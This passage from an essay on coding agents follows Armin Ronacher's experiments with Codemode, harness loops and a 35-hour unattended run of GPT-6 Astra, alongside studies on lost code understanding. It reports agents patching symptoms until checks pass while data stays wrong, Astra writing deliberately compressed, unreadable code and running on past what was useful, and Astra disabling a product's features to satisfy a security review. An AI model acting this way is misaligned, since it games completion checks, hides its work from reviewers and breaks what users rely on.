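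In November, Ronacher had described two ways to get this result. A sub-agent can keep trying until it succeeds, then report the solution with a brief summary of what didn't work. With Anthropic's models, the harness can instead remove the failures from the conversation, though he hadn't had much success with this. Such an edit also forces the provider to process everything after that point again, because it can reuse its stored processing only for the unchanged start of the conversation.

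He had no measurements for either method, and he found testing the hardest part of building agents. The sub-agent seems better when a task is easy to separate from the rest, because the failures never enter the main context.

### Codemode

By October 2026, Ronacher had a new version of the mostly deterministic script. *What is Codemode* (Ronacher, 2026) describes a feature of Pi that lets the model write a short JavaScript program to call its tools. The program can pass one tool's output directly to another, run several calls at once and return only the result, so the intermediate text never enters the model's context.

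In one session, the agent wrote a program to find out how users felt about Pi. The program fetched 100 open issues from GitHub, shortened the long ones and sent each to a small classifier model, which judged how positive and how frustrated the writer was. The loop and the shortening were ordinary code, and only the judgements came from a model. This is close to what Ronacher had wanted from print mode, except that the agent writes the program when it needs one. Agents often look at five or ten items to see what the data is like before writing a program for the rest, whereas someone who writes a stored script in advance has to guess what the data will be like.

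Codemode also suits sub-agents because it runs inside the harness, which starts them, and can call the harness's tools directly. Its sandbox has no network or file access of its own. The command line can only combine programs. Ronacher thought a command-line program could pass requests for sub-agents to the harness, but only crudely.

In *Your MCP Doesn’t Need 30 Tools*, Ronacher (2025) had already proposed replacing a long list of tools with a single one that accepts code. He credits Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, with naming the idea. InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Experimental Code Mode to Orchestrate Tool Calls with JavaScript* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given Claude Code an experimental version that can chain and filter the agent's commands, file reads and edits.

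Codemode doesn't make the model calls more reliable. If the classifier were right 95% of the time, it would misclassify about five of the 100 issues. That hardly matters for a quick survey of users' mood, because each mistake affects only one issue. But if a program needs five model calls in a row, each relying on the last, the same error rate would spoil nearly a quarter of the runs.

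## Lost attention and agents left to run alone

Ronacher ended the July 2025 essay with a warning about his own attention. Language models already made it easy to stop thinking like an engineer, and he noticed that relying on automation made it even easier. Over time he also began to overestimate what the agent could do. When he stopped paying attention, code quality dropped, he wasted time, and he neither understood the work nor learned from it. He could read each change as it arrived, but catching up later was much harder. Restructuring code takes less effort with agents, but it still takes some, and changes often break things that used to work.

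These problems can make each other worse. Suppose a developer accepts ten changes from an agent and reads only the first three, which are fine. He misses a mistake in the fifth, so he still trusts the agent and has little reason to read the eleventh. By the time the mistake causes trouble, several later changes may depend on it, and he has to work out what they all do before he can safely fix it.

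### What experiments found about understanding

Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether AI help reduces programmers' understanding. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closest to Ronacher's situation. In that study, 54 computer science students built a browser-based variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers didn't tell the students that questions would follow.

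The agent users built more accurate games in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given part was for. Everyone then had to add features, including a reset button, without an agent. The agent users did only slightly better at this, and did worse once the researchers adjusted for the better code they had started from.

Students who reviewed the agent's edits and accepted them file by file scored 78% on the questions, against 62% for those who let changes through automatically, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. Only seven students reviewed edits this way, and they tended to know more about web programming beforehand. One agent user wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." The students recognised that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it.

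*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) found a smaller loss on smaller jobs. Its 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java unaided and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a third the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they wrote unaided, 80% in the code they wrote with the model and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code.

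Participants also spent about 30 seconds longer searching the model's code than their own, which is little compared with the ten minutes of programming the model had saved them. But each task covered only one function, and some participants who noticed little difference expected it to grow with larger tasks. Participants didn't use the time they saved to check the code. Screen recordings showed that they tested about as much with the model as without it, and ten admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially.

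The harm was clearer when programmers were learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior engineers two tasks using a Python library they didn't know. Half had a GPT-4o assistant. On a quiz taken immediately afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

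People's habits seemed to matter a good deal. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the four people who delegated everything averaged 39%. Seven others, who asked only conceptual questions and used the answers to complete the tasks themselves, averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. The groups were tiny and people chose how to work, so their habits may not have caused the difference in scores.

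Programmers may also misjudge how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help didn't improve people's understanding of code, and it slowed their reactions on a test of mental workload by 11.2%. Their own reports didn't show the extra load.

The loss of understanding is therefore the best-supported part of Ronacher's warning. Most of these experiments used models that were old or small by 2026 standards, but better models may not fix the problem. In Balepur's experiment, people who used agents understood less even though their code was better. Nobody followed the participants for months, so the experiments can't confirm that people trust agents more over time, or that a real project gets worse as a result.

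### A loop outside the agent

Some programmers now deliberately let agents run without a developer's attention. Normally the user looks at the result when the agent stops. In June 2026, Ronacher's *The Coming Loop* described a harness loop that runs around the agent's own loop. A task waits in a queue, an agent attempts it and stops, and the harness checks whether the work is finished, which it can do with a test or another model's judgement. If the work isn't finished, the harness can continue the session with a new message, start a new session with different context, or send the task to another machine. Ronacher thinks the signal from this check only has to be useful enough to drive another attempt.

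Ronacher hadn't had much success with running agents in loops for code he cared about. He wants to be able to explain what his software does without first asking a machine, and he found that code from loops was too defensive and too complicated. When a model encounters a failure, it tends to add a defence at that spot instead of making the bad state impossible, and a loop repeats this.

Suppose a shop's import script sometimes saves an order without a currency, and a loop has to fix whatever crashes.

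| Pass | What crashes | Defence the agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sales report | Treat a missing currency as euros |
| 2 | The invoice email | Skip orders without a currency |
| 3 | The refund page | Use the currency of the customer's country |

Nothing crashes after the third pass, so the harness marks the task as finished. But an American customer's $40 order now counts as €40 in the sales report, never gets an invoice, and would still be refunded in dollars. A better fix would be to correct the import script and the existing orders, then make the database reject any order without a currency, so that none of the three defences are needed. A developer watching the second pass would probably have asked why currencies were missing.

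Other programmers have noticed similar behaviour. Practitioners quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said agents often layered new logic on existing code instead of reorganising it. Some teams then had agents diagnose the bugs because people couldn't understand the code. Anthropic's engineers had a related problem while building their own replacement for Git. In a passage that Willison quotes, they praise automated reviews in which a model looks for flaws, but say they had to steer Claude away from over-engineering against hypothetical problems.

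### Jobs that suit a loop

Ronacher finds that loops already work "astonishingly well" for some jobs. He used one to port MiniJinja, his template engine, to Go. In performance work, an agent can try a change, time it and discard it if the program is no faster. Loops also suit security scanning and most kinds of research. These jobs either translate existing code or produce findings and experiments that nobody has to maintain. Ronacher thinks these traits matter more than whether a machine can measure the goal.

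One of his examples is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the Zig language to Rust. Willison points out that Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions. Even so, Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, spent most of the port's 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output for problems and having Claude edit the loop to fix them.

Ronacher also doubts that programmers can opt out. Attackers and security researchers will run loops against software whether or not its developers use them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, are already overwhelmed by reports, most of them AI-generated, even though curl's core development uses little AI as far as Ronacher knows. Small teams that use loops may also build products faster than larger competitors. He fears that projects will come to depend on machines for maintenance, and asks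 what happens if the models become too expensive or trade restrictions cut off access.

The security argument for loops is stronger for handling reports than for writing code. A maintainer with 200 incoming reports needs help reproducing and sorting them, and Ronacher suggests defenders might use loops only for that. They could still write the patches themselves. Competition puts more pressure on people than security does to let loops write lasting code, at least where customers care more about new features than occasional faults.

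### Thirty-five hours with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Ronacher let OpenAI's new model run for a weekend without oversight. *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) describes the goal as a version of Python with virtual threads and lexical scoping. Virtual threads are lightweight threads that the language itself manages, so a program can run many at once. Lexical scoping here means that a variable can belong to a single block of code, such as a loop body, whereas ordinary Python would keep it available throughout the function.

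Ronacher let the model decide how to do the work. It could manage its own context, keep records in a folder called `agent-notes` and start sub-agents. He turned it off after 35 hours, while it was still running. By then it had made 79 commits and added a net 75,000 lines of code, and the agents had exchanged about 1,400 messages. The run would have cost about $1,200 at API prices. Ronacher gives two figures for the tokens used, around 4 billion and around 1 billion, without explaining the difference. He got "absolutely nothing of value" from the run and didn't learn from it how to set up a better one.

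Ronacher learned that the model, Astra, often edited files with dense Python scripts instead of the harness's editing tool, which made its changes almost impossible to follow as they happened. It then committed code in the same compressed style, mostly in tests, with several statements on one line and hardly any spaces. He measured two of the tests, and they used about 10% fewer tokens than properly formatted versions.

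A formatter could restore the missing spaces but not make the code's unexplained numbers any clearer. The new code called `_task_accelerator[6](task)` to register a scheduled task and used position 8 in the same list for another kind of task. A reader can't tell what either number means without finding the code that built the list. Elsewhere, a C function chose between dozens of operations by number. It began as a helper for tests, but other code had started to rely on it shortly before Ronacher stopped the run.

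The agents' notes became stranger too. Task names began as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5a, then became 8a1 and eventually "8b2c2b2b checkpoint1".

Ronacher suspects that training rewards the model for finishing long tasks and using few tokens, with little penalty for code that people can't read. Habits that save tokens in throwaway scripts would carry over into code meant to last. This is conjecture, since he can't see how OpenAI trains its models. It fits the compressed tests well but explains the task names less well, because a name like "8b2c2b2b checkpoint1" hardly saves tokens. A simpler explanation is that the agents kept dividing unfinished tasks and never reorganised the list.

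The experiment was also hard, because changing how Python handles threads and variables affects much of the language, and Ronacher called prompting a model this way stupid. His earlier experiments of this kind had produced imperfect but digestible software, but they typically didn't run as long, so the comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect. He saw the same habits during ordinary programming with Astra, which strengthens the case against its style.

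Other early users agreed with him more about Astra's failure to stop than about the quality of its work. Schmalbach (2026), in *My First Week With GPT-6 Astra*, found that jobs GPT-5.5 might finish in 30 minutes could take Astra 12 or 24 hours, because it kept checking its work and finding more to do. Schmalbach spent perhaps an hour a day giving instructions but still used up two $200 subscriptions in a week. He called the work good, but went back to GPT-5.5 for everyday use.

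Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was more enthusiastic. Its testers had early access, used more than 20 billion tokens and reported that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. Much of their work was training models, labelling data and running pipelines, where the result matters more than how readable the scripts are. Both accounts could easily be right about the jobs they describe.

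OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, advertises a "cleaner code style" and better results with fewer output tokens. Cleaner style would address one of Ronacher's complaints, but if he is right about the cause, pressure to use fewer tokens could make the style worse. A company's description of its own model is also weak evidence about the code the model would write 30 hours into a run.

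### Testing instead of reading

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, takes nearly the opposite position. In a statement that Ronacher quotes at the start of *The Coming Loop*, Cherny says he no longer prompts Claude because he has loops that do it. "My job is to write loops," he says. Cherny has an obvious interest in the product, but he has also used it at scale himself. By September 2026, Anthropic was merging more than 30,000 code changes a day, up from about 2,500 in May.

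Cherny doesn't trust the loops on their own. In a September comment quoted by Willison, he wrote that production code from Claude should meet a higher standard than code from people. Anthropic uses many tests and lint rules, searches for bugs daily with random inputs, and runs automated reviews and refactoring. Cherny warned that without such guardrails, the result can be a mess that is hard to maintain. He and Ronacher therefore seem to agree that unattended agents can produce such a mess by default, but they disagree about whether automated checks can prevent it.

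Dan Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, argues in detail that they can. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a processor design company that didn't review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines constantly ran tests, most of them new and randomly generated, for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu considers this far safer than the usual reliance on human review, and is comfortable shipping agents' code in the same way.

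The rule a random test checks determines which bugs it can find. In the example of the shop's missing currency, a test could create thousands of random orders and refunds, but if it checked only that nothing crashes, all three of the agent's defences would pass. If it also checked that every paid order has an invoice and that the sales report agrees with the payments, it would expose the damage quickly.

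Luu doesn't expect agents to choose such rules well. He finds that agents write poor tests unless a person directs them, and warns that when they ship hundreds or thousands of changes a day, anything the tests don't protect "will rapidly degrade". He also hasn't managed to build a loop that improves quality without outside feedback, such as occasional human input or support tickets from users. His evidence for skipping review comes largely from Centaur, which he left in 2013, long before coding agents existed. At his current company, people still review the fixes his agents produce from support tickets.

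Even excellent tests of behaviour wouldn't catch `_task_accelerator[6](task)`, because the program works the same whether the function has a number or a name. Luu's warning about unprotected qualities applies to readability too. Ronacher allows that such code might be perfectly good for a project that only agents will ever need to understand. This is part of his worry, since the people responsible for the project would then need an agent to explain it.

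The game company Spawn has gone further than most in leaving agents to run alone. Its players change the game world by typing requests to an in-game character. In October 2026, Willison described an account by Spawn's Jacob Sansbury of how a swarm of agents develops the game autonomously and spends more than $3 million a month on tokens. The agents change the live code and release new versions every hour. About 60% of their work starts from errors, bug reports, odd log entries or feature requests, and Spawn can reverse a bad change in 30 seconds.

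Sansbury credits Claude Fable 5, and then 5.1, with making this possible. Opus 5.5 wasn't quite good enough. When Spawn asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, the model secured the insecure features by turning them off, which stopped the whole product from working. It had marked them to be turned on again after the fixes.

This is one company's account of its own methods, and a single bad job is weak evidence for ranking two models. Ronacher doesn't share the enthusiasm for Fable. He finds that when Claude Code is left to work with it for half an hour or more, the code is worse than what he was getting the previous autumn. But Spawn's agents receive constant complaints from people using the software, which his weekend run lacked. A game can also survive an hour of serious problems, and Willison had trouble imagining the same approach for software where mistakes have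 more serious consequences.
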